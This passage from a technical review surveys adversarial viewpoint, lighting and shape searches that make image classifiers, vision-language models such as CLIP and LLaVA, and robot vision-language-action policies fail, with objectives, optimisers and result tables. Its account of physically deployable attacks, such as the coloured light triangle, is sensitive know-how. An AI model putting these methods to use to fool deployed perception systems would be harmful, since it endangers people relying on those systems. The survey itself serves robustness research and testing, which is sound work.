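Radiance fields keep the camera's position as an explicit parameter. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a small network that stores a single object or scene. Its inputs are a point in space and a viewing direction, and its outputs are the colour and density at that point. To compute a pixel, the renderer follows a ray from the camera into the scene, queries the network at many points along it and blends the colours from front to back:

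colour = Σᵢ Tᵢ aᵢ cᵢ, where Tᵢ = (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the colour at point i, aᵢ is the opacity of the short stretch of ray around it, and Tᵢ is the share of light from point i that gets past everything in front of it. Suppose a ray crosses a thin haze with an opacity of 0.2 and then meets a car door with an opacity of 0.9. The haze contributes 20% of the pixel's colour, the door contributes 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and whatever is behind the door contributes the remaining 8%.

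Training starts from photographs with known camera positions. The program renders the same views, compares them with the photographs pixel by pixel and adjusts the network to reduce the squared differences. Dong and colleagues used 100 images per object. The trained network serves as the renderer R, and θ is the six numbers that describe the camera's pose.

Gaussian splats, the soft blobs for which Li, Ji and colleagues computed their bounds, represent a scene without a neural network. According to *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a scene stores each blob's position, size, rotation and transparency, and a colour that can vary with the viewing direction. Splats render fast enough for real-time use, which makes them attractive for robotics and driving simulation.

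In their basic form, both methods store colours as the camera recorded them, including the effects of the original lighting. A search can therefore move the camera around a photographed car but can't change the lighting, so lighting tests needed other tools.

### A distribution of bad viewpoints

Dong and colleagues' method, ViewFool, looks for a whole distribution of viewpoints p(θ) from which a classifier fails:

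maximise over p: E_{θ∼p}[ L(F(R(θ)), y) ] + λ·H(p)

The first term is the average loss over viewpoints drawn from p. The second is the entropy, H(p) = −E[log p(θ)], which measures how spread out p is. Without the entropy term, the best p would put all its weight on the single worst viewpoint, because no average can exceed the maximum. That viewpoint would be hard to reproduce exactly with a real camera, and its high loss might come from a flaw in the radiance field.

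The weight λ is only 0.01. For a normal distribution, halving the spread of all six parameters lowers the entropy by 6 × ln 2, or about 4.2, which reduces the weighted entropy term in the objective by about 0.04. This is small compared with the loss on a confident error. But the entropy falls without limit as the spread approaches zero, so the distribution cannot shrink to a point.

A radiance field is differentiable, so in principle the chain rule would give the gradient. In practice, a 400 by 400 image with 128 points on each ray involves about 20 million queries to the network, and Dong and colleagues calculated that keeping them all for the backward pass would take more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory. They estimated the gradient from complete renders instead. If p has mean μ, the estimate for the mean is:

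change in μ ∝ average of L(θ)·(θ − μ)

Suppose the program tries one camera position 10 degrees to the left of the mean, where the loss is 0.5, and one 10 degrees to the right, where it is 2.5. The average of loss times offset is (0.5 × (−10) + 2.5 × 10) / 2 = 10, so the mean moves to the right. The actual method first passes the parameters through a function that keeps them within their limits. With 50 viewpoints per step and 100 steps, a search takes 5,000 renders per object. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works as a black-box search.

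The main test used 100 digital objects, each converted into a radiance field. ResNet-50 labelled 81% of the ordinary views correctly. Random viewpoints within the allowed range fooled it 54% of the time, and viewpoints drawn from the learned distribution fooled it 89% of the time. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the figures were 48% and 82%. The allowed range was wide, including a full circle of rotation about one axis, so even random viewpoints often fooled the models.

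Dong and colleagues collected images from such viewpoints in a benchmark, ImageNet-V, and tested 40 classifiers on it. Classifiers of all kinds of architecture and training lost a great deal of accuracy. A later study trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet categories, and it scored 86% on ordinary photographs of those categories and 28% on ImageNet-V. These scores are useful for ranking classifiers, but they don't measure how often a classifier would fail in ordinary use, because the benchmark contains viewpoints that a search selected for difficulty.

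### Training on adversarial viewpoints

When Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on difficult poses, it improved greatly on the objects it had seen and hardly at all on new ones. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, tried again with more objects. They built 1,000 digital objects, ten in each of 100 ImageNet categories, turned them into radiance fields, and held back one object in ten for testing. Their training problem puts the search inside the usual minimisation:

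minimise over the weights W: Σᵢ max over pᵢ { E_{θ∼pᵢ}[ L(F_W(Rᵢ(θ)), yᵢ) ] + λ·H(pᵢ) }

Each object i has its own distribution pᵢ of bad viewpoints, and the classifier learns to reduce its loss on them.

A single normal distribution covers only one cluster of failures, and a classifier can learn that cluster while staying weak elsewhere. Ruan and colleagues therefore used a mixture of several normal distributions. On ResNet-50, a mixture of five had the same success rate as ViewFool, about 91.5%, but a higher entropy, −0.7 compared with ViewFool's −10.1. The entropy of a uniform distribution is the logarithm of its volume. If these figures use natural logarithms, the difference is equivalent to making a uniform distribution almost five times as wide in each of the six parameters.

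Repeating the full search for every object in every round of training would take too long, so after the first round the program updated the distribution of only one object per category. It also shared distributions among objects of the same category, since the viewpoints that make one sofa hard to recognise tend to do the same for other sofas.

The table shows accuracy on ordinary photographs and on adversarial views of the objects held back for testing.

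| Added to the training data | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, adversarial views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, adversarial views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| Common views | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
| Random views | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| Adversarial views | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

So the gains extended to unseen objects of familiar categories, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. Training on nine objects per category instead of one probably explains much of the difference from Alcorn and colleagues' result. Random views alone produced about half of the gain for ResNet-50 and 70% of it for ViT-B/16, much as random lighting had done in Liu and colleagues' experiment with oranges.

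The improvement was smaller on images from other sources. On ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects in varied poses, ResNet-50 rose only from 35.9% to 37.4%. It gained between 0.5 and 5.5 points on video frames of shoes, cameras, mugs, chairs and computers, and 8.5 points on MIRO, which shows each object from many sides. The adversarial views in the table are all renderings of digital objects through the same kind of radiance field, so some of the 50-point gain may come from the model adapting to how those renderings look.

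The retrained ViT-B/16's result on ImageNet-V+, a larger benchmark by Ruan and colleagues, also needs caution. It scored 75.5%, while the best of 40 classifiers with other training scored 29.4%. ImageNet-V+ shows 1,000 digital objects from 100 categories, the same numbers as in the collection used for training. If they are the same objects, the retrained network was trained on nine tenths of them.

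Omniview-Tuning, which some of the same researchers published in 2024, applies this kind of training to vision-language models. It trains the model's image encoder to produce similar representations of an object seen from different viewpoints.

### Turning objects in front of vision-language models

Many vision-language models rely on an image encoder of the type introduced by CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. One network turns the picture into a list of numbers, another does the same for a text, and training brings the two lists close together when the text describes the picture. To classify a picture, a program compares it with "a photo of a bus", "a photo of a chair" and so on. If sⱼ is the similarity to caption j, the probability of the correct caption y is:

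p(y | image) = exp(s_y) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Larger models such as LLaVA pass the output of an image encoder to a language model, which answers questions or writes a caption. An error in the encoder can therefore affect models that use it or a similar one.

Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, used this to search for failures without running the language model. Their method, AdvDreamer, starts from one photograph. A program cuts out the main object and fills in the background behind it. A reconstruction network estimates the object's 3D shape from the single view, so the search can turn, shift and resize the object using six parameters in total. An image generator then puts the object back into the scene and adds shadows. The search maximises −log p(y | image) with an evolution strategy like that of Madan and colleagues, and usually converges after 15 steps.

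Early searches fooled the encoder for the wrong reason, by producing warped shapes and objects in impossible positions. Ruan and colleagues therefore trained another network to score each image for visual quality and physical plausibility. GPT-4o scored its 120,000 training examples from 1 to 5, and volunteers checked the scores. At each step, the program takes the ten images that most mislead the encoder and keeps the five most natural. This raised average realism from 1.60 to 2.52 and plausibility from 1.39 to 2.57, again as judged by GPT-4o, but the images became less effective at fooling OpenCLIP, whose accuracy rose from 48.6% to 54.0%. The new realism and plausibility scores are near the middle of the scale, so the images are still far from convincing photographs.

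The researchers used 300 starting pictures for each task. The table compares the original pictures with random transformations, draws from the distribution the search found, and the centre of that distribution. In the first three rows the model had to name the object, and in the last three it answered questions about the picture.

| Model | Original | Random | Draws | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
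| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 98.0% | 62.6% | 54.0% | 18.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G/14 | 96.4% | 63.5% | 53.5% | 18.7% |
| BLIP-2 ViT-G/14 | 81.0% | 55.7% | 49.1% | 15.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68.6% | 56.3% | 54.3% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.6% | 51.7% | 43.4% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 56.3% | 50.7% | 50.3% |

The larger OpenCLIP model has 17 times as many parameters as the smaller one and did no better. The search for images to test GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ran against OpenAI's published CLIP encoder, and the images still lowered the two GPT models' scores by about 25 points.

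But random transformations account for 19 of the 25 points that GPT-4o lost. The objects in the original pictures were not cut out, reconstructed and reinserted, so the random column mixes the effect of turning an object with the effect of redrawing it. Redrawing each object in its original pose would separate the two. The question-answering scores have a further problem. Moving an object, like editing an attribute, can change the right answer if the question is about where the object is or which way it faces.

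Ruan and colleagues also built a benchmark of 215 difficult images and tested 13 models on it. Most scored below 50%, and Claude 3 scored 30%.

### Searching over light

*When Lighting Deceives* (2025) relights photographs with a set of adjustable light sources and compares random settings with optimised ones. GPT-4 scored how well each model's captions matched the pictures, out of 100. LLaVA-1.5 scored 78.6 on the originals, 69.0 under random lighting and 63.7 under optimised lighting. OpenFlamingo scored 70.2, 66.4 and 53.9. Across the five models tested, random lighting produced between about a quarter and two thirds of the drop seen under optimised lighting, which suggests that some models have trouble with unusual lighting in general, while others fail mainly under particular arrangements of lights.

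In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) restricted the change to a triangular patch of coloured light. Nine parameters describe the patch's position, size, shape and colour. A genetic algorithm searches over them by combining and mutating the most successful patches. They tested their method and three earlier ones on four CLIP-type models with 300 photographs. The table shows the percentage of objects each model still named correctly.

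| Change of light | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI's CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 98 | 98 | 93 |
| Natural light spots | 94 | 97 | 97 | 93 |
| Shadow | 84 | 82 | 95 | 79 |
| Optimised light sources (*When Lighting Deceives*) | 46 | 64 | 84 | 51 |
| Coloured triangle | 29 | 23 | 36 | 11 |

The triangle also reduced caption scores by 16 to 28 points and question-answering accuracy by 38 to 57 points. LLaVA-1.5, for example, fell from 68% correct to 24%.

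The most harmful changes in the table are also the least ordinary. Spots of natural light had almost no effect, and shadows did moderate damage. To keep the triangle inconspicuous, Zhao and colleagues limited its radius to a fifth of the image's shorter side, so it covers at most about 5% of a square picture. They reported no human ratings of how noticeable it was. The digital version appears to blend a flat colour over the picture at half strength. This can darken a white surface, which real light cannot do, so the patch acts partly like a translucent sticker on the object.

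Tests with real light on real objects support the basic finding but don't establish a general error rate. Zhao and colleagues recorded short videos and counted the frames in which a model named the object wrongly. The patch worked better against EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP than against OpenAI's CLIP. In the digital test, OpenAI's CLIP had been the most vulnerable of the four models and EVA-CLIP the least, so the digital ranking poorly predicted the physical one. For captions and questions, they show individual errors, such as models mistaking a backpack for a vase, but not how often errors occurred.

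The models in this 2026 study (LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and OpenFlamingo) all came out in 2023, so the results cannot be carried over to the much more capable systems that companies have released since.

### Unusual poses without an optimiser

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and AI models on images of 51 objects, rendered upright and in random rotations from ordinary 3D models on a plain background. For each image, they chose between two labels, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The wrong label was one that another classifier, EfficientNet, had scored as plausible.

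| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
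| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

People with unlimited viewing time recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones, taking about two seconds. This matters for every search over pose because it suggests that an object's correct label usually stays the same after a large rotation. Most models lost between 14 and 46 points of accuracy, while the two Gemini models came close to human accuracy. The five classifiers did well on objects rotated by only 10 degrees, so the artificial look of the renderings cannot explain their errors.

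The test was somewhat biased against neural networks, since Ollikka and colleagues picked nearly half of the 96 rotated images because EfficientNet had got them wrong. When they scored the other half separately, people were again almost perfect and the best of the five classifiers reached 82%. The images EfficientNet had got wrong were also harder for other networks. The five classifiers were right on 54% of them and 80% of the rest, while people found the two halves about equally easy.

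Gemini may have done well because it trained on more pictures, or on more pictures of rotated objects. The 3D models were also available online, and Ollikka and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini's training data might have included them. Its score also depended on wording, and another version of the question lowered it from 95% to 91% on the harder images. Nobody outside the company can determine how much each factor mattered, but Gemini's scores do show that not every large model of 2024 failed on unusual poses. The companies have since replaced all the chat models in the table, and we can't infer how the newer models would do from Claude 3's failures or Gemini 1.5's success.

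### Faults in the scene model

Ollikka and colleagues did not need a learned scene model. When a test does use one, an optimiser may find a viewpoint that the scene model draws badly instead of one that the tested model handles badly. Hull and colleagues trained Gaussian splats of a car after replacing its appearance from above with a road surface in the training images. The detector YOLOv8 found the car from 80 of 110 ordinary viewpoints but missed it from 78 of 80 overhead ones. In another test, they changed only the colours of the splats, and within 11 steps a detector labelled the car a person with more than 70% confidence. These manipulations were deliberate, but a scene model fitted to too few photographs can also contain unchecked views that a search over viewpoints will reach.

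ViewFool's entropy term, which favors a broad range of viewpoints, is meant to guard against failures caused by rendering flaws. Dong and colleagues argue that a chance flaw is unlikely to fool a classifier across such a range. That is plausible for flaws that appear only from certain angles, but the argument doesn't cover flaws visible from every side, such as a blurred texture.

Dong and colleagues also tested the argument by comparing each radiance field with the object it was meant to reproduce. The table gives the percentage of the 100 objects that fooled the classifier from the viewpoint the search found, first in the radiance field and then in what they call the "real image". The objects were digital, so this presumably means a picture of the original 3D model, not a photograph.

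| Camera movement | ResNet-50, radiance field | ResNet-50, original | ViT-B/16, radiance field | ViT-B/16, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts only | 67 | 46 | 59 | 32 |
| Rotations only | 96 | 92 | 91 | 85 |
| Both | 98 | 91 | 92 | 88 |

Almost all failures caused by rotation persisted, but nearly a third of those caused by shifts disappeared for ResNet-50 and almost half for ViT-B/16. Under rotation, the entropy term reduced the gap between radiance field and original from 10 points to 4 for ResNet-50. For shifts, it widened the gap slightly. A large rotation probably makes an image hard to classify however well it is rendered, while with a small shift, rendering flaws are more likely to change the result.

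Most of these studies include a random baseline, which partly controls for flaws in the scene model. Random viewpoints pass through the same scene model, so they measure how much its average flaws worsen the tested system's performance, but they cannot measure the effect of rare flaws that an optimiser would find. AdvDreamer's naturalness score catches some of these rare flaws, but only visible ones, so a faint pattern that acts like a pixel perturbation could pass.

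The most direct check is to rebuild the scene with a real object, as Ruan and colleagues did for the poses that AdvDreamer found. They placed 12 common objects in those poses and filmed 3,807 frames. OpenCLIP had recognised every object in its normal position and none in AdvDreamer's images, but it recognised the object in 51.3% of the filmed frames. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 83.3% in the normal position to 25.0% in the generated images and 33.6% on film. Roughly half of OpenCLIP's failures and most of LLaVA's therefore persisted with a real object and camera. Ruan and colleagues attribute the difference between the generated and filmed results to changes in the camera and in the general look of the images, though errors by the reconstruction network would have the same effect. They did not film the objects in randomly chosen poses, so it is unclear how much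 harder the selected poses were than other unusual poses.

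## Tests of robot policies in varied scenes, 2025 to 2026

A vision-language-action policy turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", directly into robot movements. A typical policy outputs seven numbers at each step: three for how far the gripper should move, three for how far it should turn, and one for opening or closing it. The arm moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats until the robot finishes the task or runs out of time. Researchers call each attempt an episode.

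As in the braking system, each action changes the next picture, so small errors can build up. If an episode has 200 steps and each step has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the task, the robot succeeds only 13% of the time. With a 0.1% chance, it succeeds 82% of the time. Real policies do better than this calculation suggests, because a robot that misses a grasp can often try again. A robot can also carry a bowl to a plate in many ways, so an unusual movement isn't necessarily wrong. A tester therefore has to run the whole episode and check whether the robot completed the task.

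Some researchers use an optimiser to find scenes in which a particular robot policy fails. Others build a fixed set of altered scenes and run every policy on it.

### Searching for scenes that defeat a policy

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, ran an optimised search on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks. It has four suites of ten tasks each: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. They searched over three kinds of change separately:

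- the rotation of an important object, described by three angles without limits, so that a cup may lie on its side
- a spot of light, described by its position (x, y), radius σ and intensity I
- the position on the table of an ordinary picture, such as a barcode, described by two numbers

The light's brightness at a point z falls off smoothly from its centre:

L(z) = I · exp( −‖z − (x, y)‖² / 2σ² )

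The optimiser was CMA-ES, an evolution strategy like the one Madan and colleagues used. It ran for 50 rounds and drew ten scenes in each from a normal distribution. The score was:

−Σᵢ cos(Aᵢ, A′ᵢ) + λ · 1{the task fails}

Aᵢ is the policy's action at step i in the original scene, and A′ᵢ is its action at the same step in the altered scene. The cosine is 1 if the two actions point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. This part of the score guides the search before it has found any failures, but only roughly, because once the arm has taken a different route, the correct action at step i may also be different. The robot can still succeed by a different route, so the second part of the score is a large bonus for failure.

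The table shows the percentage of episodes that failed, averaged over the four suites. The second and third numbers in each cell are for random and optimised changes.

| Policy | Unaltered | Object rotation | Light | Picture on the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5 | 56 → 83 | 38 → 63 | 33 → 71 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 42 → 68 | 26 → 48 | 21 → 56 |
| UniVLA | 7.3 | 49.5 → 88 | 12.5 → 34.5 | 14.3 → 63.8 |
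| π0.5 | 4.0 | 35 → 86 | 5 → 12 | 12 → 46 |

The search made a larger difference here than in many of the earlier studies. Random rotations raised π0.5's failure rate by 31 percentage points, and optimised ones raised it by 82. When Liu and colleagues made the optimised distribution ten times as wide, π0.5's failure rate on the Spatial suite fell from 98% to 18%, the same as with random rotations. The worst rotations therefore seem to lie in a small part of the space, so random tests would seldom find them.

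Some of these failures may not be perception errors, since a gripper may be unable to pick up an overturned bowl however well the policy recognises it. The tests that changed the light or the picture on the table avoided this problem because they didn't change what the robot had to do. Light had little effect on π0.5, even though optimised lighting had caused many errors in vision-language models.

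Liu and colleagues conclude that the effects build up in long tasks. Errors can build up over an episode, but these results don't show that longer tasks are generally more sensitive to the scene. OpenVLA failed in 98% of episodes in the Long suite with optimised rotations, but it already failed in 46.3% of unaltered episodes there, and the rotations added fewer percentage points than in any other suite. π0.5 failed most often in the Spatial suite (98%), compared with 84% in Long, 88% in Object and 73% in Goal. Only OpenVLA-OFT had its largest increase in the Long suite.

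Retraining π0.5 on scenes from the search reduced its failure rate from 85.8% to 56.8% for rotations, from 45.5% to 24.3% for the picture and from 12.3% to 6.3% for lighting. The failure rate in unaltered scenes rose only from 4% to 5%. On a real robot arm, all three kinds of change also caused failures, often with jerky movements.

### Reshaping the object

In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched over the shapes of objects. They tested a policy that chose grasps from a 3D scan, another that opened drawers, and two versions of a third that pushed a USB plug into a socket, but no vision-language-action policies. The method needs only a simulator and a measure of success, so it could also test policies that follow instructions.

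The program moves a few "handle" points on an object's surface, keeps some "anchor" points fixed, and computes a smooth shape for the rest. A person can choose the handles, or GPT-4o can choose them from pictures with numbered points, to find changes that look plausible but are likely to cause failure. The search tries many sets of displacements, simulates the policy with each new shape in varied starting positions, and keeps the most harmful shapes. Each round changes only some of the handles, to refine one part of a shape without spoiling the rest.

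An optional limit τ keeps the changes small. If dᵢ is the displacement of handle i and there are M handles, the rule is:

(1/M) Σ ‖dᵢ‖ ≤ τ

If the handles move 6 millimetres on average and the limit is 3, the program halves every displacement. The shape still changes in the same direction, but less.

The table shows the drop in success rate on the worst shape found, as a percentage of the original rate. For the limited search, GPT-4o chose the handles in the grasping task, and people chose them in the other tasks.

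| Task | Handles chosen by GPT-4o | Handles chosen by people | With the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping 22 household objects | 76.3 | 63.4 | 58.3 |
| Opening a drawer | 61.9 | 98.9 | 44.7 |
| Inserting a plug, from position readings | 67.4 | 74.0 | 60.9 |
| Inserting a plug, with a 3D scan | 77.7 | 71.7 | 43.4 |

Random displacements of GPT-4o's handles reduced grasping success by 65.1%, so the optimiser added only about 11 points. All these figures are probably a little too high, because the worst result among many noisy measurements is partly due to chance.

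The policy that uses only position readings gets no information about the plug's shape, so its failures must come from how the altered plug touches the socket or turns in the gripper. A search over shapes therefore finds mechanical failures as well as perception errors.

Trials with 3D-printed objects gave results close to those in simulation. A real arm inserted the original plug in 90% of 40 trials, one altered plug in 22.5% (the simulator had predicted 25%) and another in 55% (predicted 45%). With 20 grasps per object, success fell from 80% to 30% for a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for a screwdriver.

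Goel and colleagues then retrained a separate copy of the insertion policy on each altered plug, together with the original. On the real arm, success with the altered plugs rose to 90% and 82.5%. They report no loss of performance on the original plug, but one copy's success rate with that plug fell from 96% to 87.5% in simulation. They tested each copy only on the original plug and the altered one it had trained on, so the results don't show whether it would work with other shapes.

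### Ten thousand fixed variations

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 10,030 altered LIBERO tasks. The tasks vary seven factors: object layout, the external camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. For example, the camera may move up to twice as far away, move around the scene or turn by 2 to 10 degrees. The light may change in colour or direction, produce stronger highlights or cast no shadows. Fei and colleagues sorted the tasks into five difficulty levels by running four policies on them.

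The table shows the percentage of episodes that succeeded. The last two rows come from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* by Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), who took the π0.5 scores from another study and tested their own policy, w²VLA.

| Policy and year of the test | Unaltered | Camera | Starting pose | Light | Layout | All seven factors |
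|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, 2025 | 76.5 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 28.5 | 15.6 |
| UniVLA, 2025 | 95.2 | 1.8 | 46.2 | 69.0 | 31.9 | 42.9 |
| π0, 2025 | 94.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 85.0 | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, 2025 | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 74.2 | 69.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera, 2025 | 95.3 | 10.4 | 38.7 | 76.8 | 69.9 | 55.8 |
| π0.5, 2026 | 96.9 | 72.0 | 76.6 | 96.1 | 86.0 | 84.6 |
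| w²VLA, 2026 | 88.6 | 9.8 | 59.9 | 87.0 | 67.3 | 69.7 |

In 2025, changes to the camera position and the robot's starting pose hurt performance most. Older policies collapsed under these changes. π0.5 handles both much better, though moving the camera still lowers its score by about 25 points.

A second camera on the robot's wrist explains some of the differences. LIBERO-Plus moves only the external camera, so a policy with a wrist camera keeps one familiar view. Without the wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT's score on the moved-camera tests fell from 56.4% to 10.4%. When Fei and colleagues replaced the external view with a black image, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of episodes.

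Several policies also seemed to have memorised where objects usually are. Adding unfamiliar objects to the table did little harm to π0 and some others, but moving the target object harmed them much more. When Fei and colleagues changed both the instruction and the goal to a different object in the same scene, success dropped to almost zero because the robots still tended to go for the original object.

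Fei and colleagues also applied changes in pairs to OpenVLA-OFT, running 2,000 episodes for each combination. They measured whether two changes together do more harm than their separate effects would suggest. If s₀₀ is the success rate without changes, s₁₀ and s₀₁ are the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ is the rate with both, their measure is negative when:

s₁₁ < s₁₀ · s₀₁ / s₀₀

For example, if a policy succeeds 95% of the time in the original scene and 60% with either change alone, it should succeed about 38% of the time with both. OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than this calculation predicts. As with the detector SqueezeDet, testing one change at a time would miss some failures.

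Retraining on more than 20,000 successful episodes from varied scenes raised the overall success rate of one version of OpenVLA-OFT from 67.9% to 79.5%. The rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with moved cameras, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with altered starting poses. The training scenes came from the same kind of generator as the test scenes, so the improvement may be smaller for changes outside the benchmark.

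### Why w²VLA failed when the camera moved

Tsagkas and colleagues' w²VLA fell from 88.6% in the original scenes to 9.8% with moved cameras. The policy handles an object's location separately from the skill to perform, so that it can apply a skill to objects it didn't practise with. It represents the location as a map of the camera image, with high values where the object appears.

According to Tsagkas and colleagues, the policy learns to match each place in the image to an arm movement, and that mapping is correct only for the camera position used in training. If the camera shifts left, a bowl that hasn't moved appears further right in the image, and the arm reaches too far right.

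In this experiment, the simulator gave the policy a map of exactly which pixels the target object covered, so a failure to find the object in the image can't explain the collapse. This supports their account. They suggest using depth measurements and the camera's known position to convert the map into three-dimensional positions relative to the robot.

### Camera positions that go with success

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic simulator to test policies trained on recordings of real robots. On 120 new tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 28.0% of episodes, a far lower rate than in LIBERO, where it had trained on demonstrations of the same tasks.

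For two simple tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl, they also estimated which scene parameters go with success. They varied the parameters at random, recorded the outcomes and trained a neural network to approximate:

p(θ | success) ∝ p(success | θ) · p(θ)

If the tester draws all camera positions equally often, p(θ) is constant, and the result is highest where the policy succeeds most often. This maps good and bad conditions over the whole range, unlike a search for the worst scene.

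Successful episodes clustered near the wrist camera's normal position but covered a wider range of external camera positions. π0.5 succeeded 85% of the time when Yang and colleagues moved the external camera and 60% when they moved the wrist camera. The rates were 45% and 25% for π0-FAST, and 50% and 10% for π0. Success was most likely with objects about half a metre from the robot's base, probably because the arm reaches that distance easily.

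Yang and colleagues conclude that the position of the wrist camera matters more. LIBERO-Plus can't test this, because it never moves the wrist camera. Shifting a camera sideways by 3 centimetres changes its angle to an object 15 centimetres away by about 11 degrees, but to an object a metre away by less than 2. A small error in mounting a wrist camera can therefore change the picture a great deal, while an external camera has to move much further for the same effect.

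π0.5 succeeded in 90% to 100% of episodes under altered lighting, but π0 never succeeded with added shadows or overexposed images. Yang and colleagues' general statement that the models were robust to lighting therefore doesn't apply to π0.

### Training for moved cameras

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, trained π0.5 to choose the same action from different views of the same scene. A simulator rendered each moment of a demonstration from the usual camera position and from another, which gave 338,575 pairs of images.

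π0.5 produces a movement by starting with random numbers and adjusting them step by step. At each step, the network computes the direction of the adjustment, v. The training loss for a pair is:

½ ( ‖v₀ − u‖² + ‖v₁ − u‖² ) + λ ‖v₁ − v₀‖²

Here v₀ and v₁ are the directions computed from the two images, and u is the direction that leads to the demonstrated movement. The first term trains the policy to act correctly from both views. The second adds a penalty when v₀ and v₁ differ. At the chosen setting, λ = 0.1, disagreement between the views is penalized about 2.8 times as heavily as it would be without the second term.

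Huang and colleagues blacked out the wrist camera so that the policy couldn't rely on an unaltered view. Their success rates are therefore not comparable with π0.5's 72.0% in the earlier table.

| Training of π0.5 | Original camera | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|
| Usual view only | 91.1% | 16.8% |
| Image pairs, without the consistency term | 93.6% | 79.8% |
| Image pairs, with the consistency term | 94.2% | 87.2% |
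| Consistency term applied to mismatched scenes | 50.8% | 25.8% |

Most of the improvement came from training on more camera positions, and the consistency term added 7.4 points. On a real robot, with camera positions that weren't in the training data, the term raised successes from 48 to 67 out of 90. But when the training pairs included cameras raised by 8 degrees, the policy with the term did worse at 15 degrees than the one without it. The method also needs several cameras recording the same moment, which most collections of robot demonstrations lack.

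*WARP-VLA* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) handles a displaced wrist camera with an adapter, a small network placed between the policy's image encoder and the rest of the policy. The adapter converts the encoder's output for the displaced camera into what the encoder would have produced for the original camera position. It contains 15 specialised parts, 13 for different sideways and upward shifts and two for tilt, and estimates from the image how to combine them, so it doesn't need the camera's position as an input. The policy itself needs no retraining.

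Lee and colleagues trained the adapter on LIBERO demonstrations re-rendered with the wrist camera shifted by up to 6 centimetres and tilted by up to 10 degrees. It raised π0.5's average success rate with displaced wrist cameras from 39.2% to 78.3%. They report that it also helped on real robots without further training.

### What a fixed set misses, and what a search costs

A fixed set of scenes gives every policy the same test, so scores from 2025 and 2026 can be compared. But it contains only the scenes its designers chose, and a new policy may fail in others. On LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 failed in 14% of tasks with an altered layout. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it failed in 35% of episodes with randomly rotated objects and 86% with optimised rotations. The two tests change different things, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the effect of the optimiser alone, but it does show that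 a policy with a good layout score can still fail often in other arrangements. Developers can also raise a policy's score by training on the kinds of change in a public benchmark, without necessarily making it better at handling other changes.

A search adapts to each policy, but its results are harder to compare across policies because each one faces different scenes. The search also has to be repeated whenever the policy changes. Fifty rounds of ten scenes take at least 500 episodes. At half a minute per episode, that is more than four hours for one kind of change in one task. Three kinds of change in all 40 LIBERO tasks would take 60,000 episodes, or about three weeks on a single simulator, compared with three and a half days for one run of LIBERO-Plus.

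Changing shapes makes a search take longer. Goel and colleagues' program needs 22 seconds to compute each new shape, and a search tries hundreds of them. They left out an optional refinement step that would have raised this to ten minutes per shape. Predictive red teaming saves time by estimating how a policy would perform in a changed scene without running the robot there.

Chance further increases the number of episodes a search needs, because the same policy can both succeed and fail in the same scene. Yang and colleagues calculate that with ten episodes, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. If a search runs each scene only once, bad luck can look like a real weakness, but running every scene ten times takes ten times as many episodes. One compromise is to search with single episodes and then repeat only the worst scenes many times. The repeats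 also correct the exaggerated failure rates that come from picking the worst results.

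## Whether simulated failures occur in the real world, 2020 to 2026

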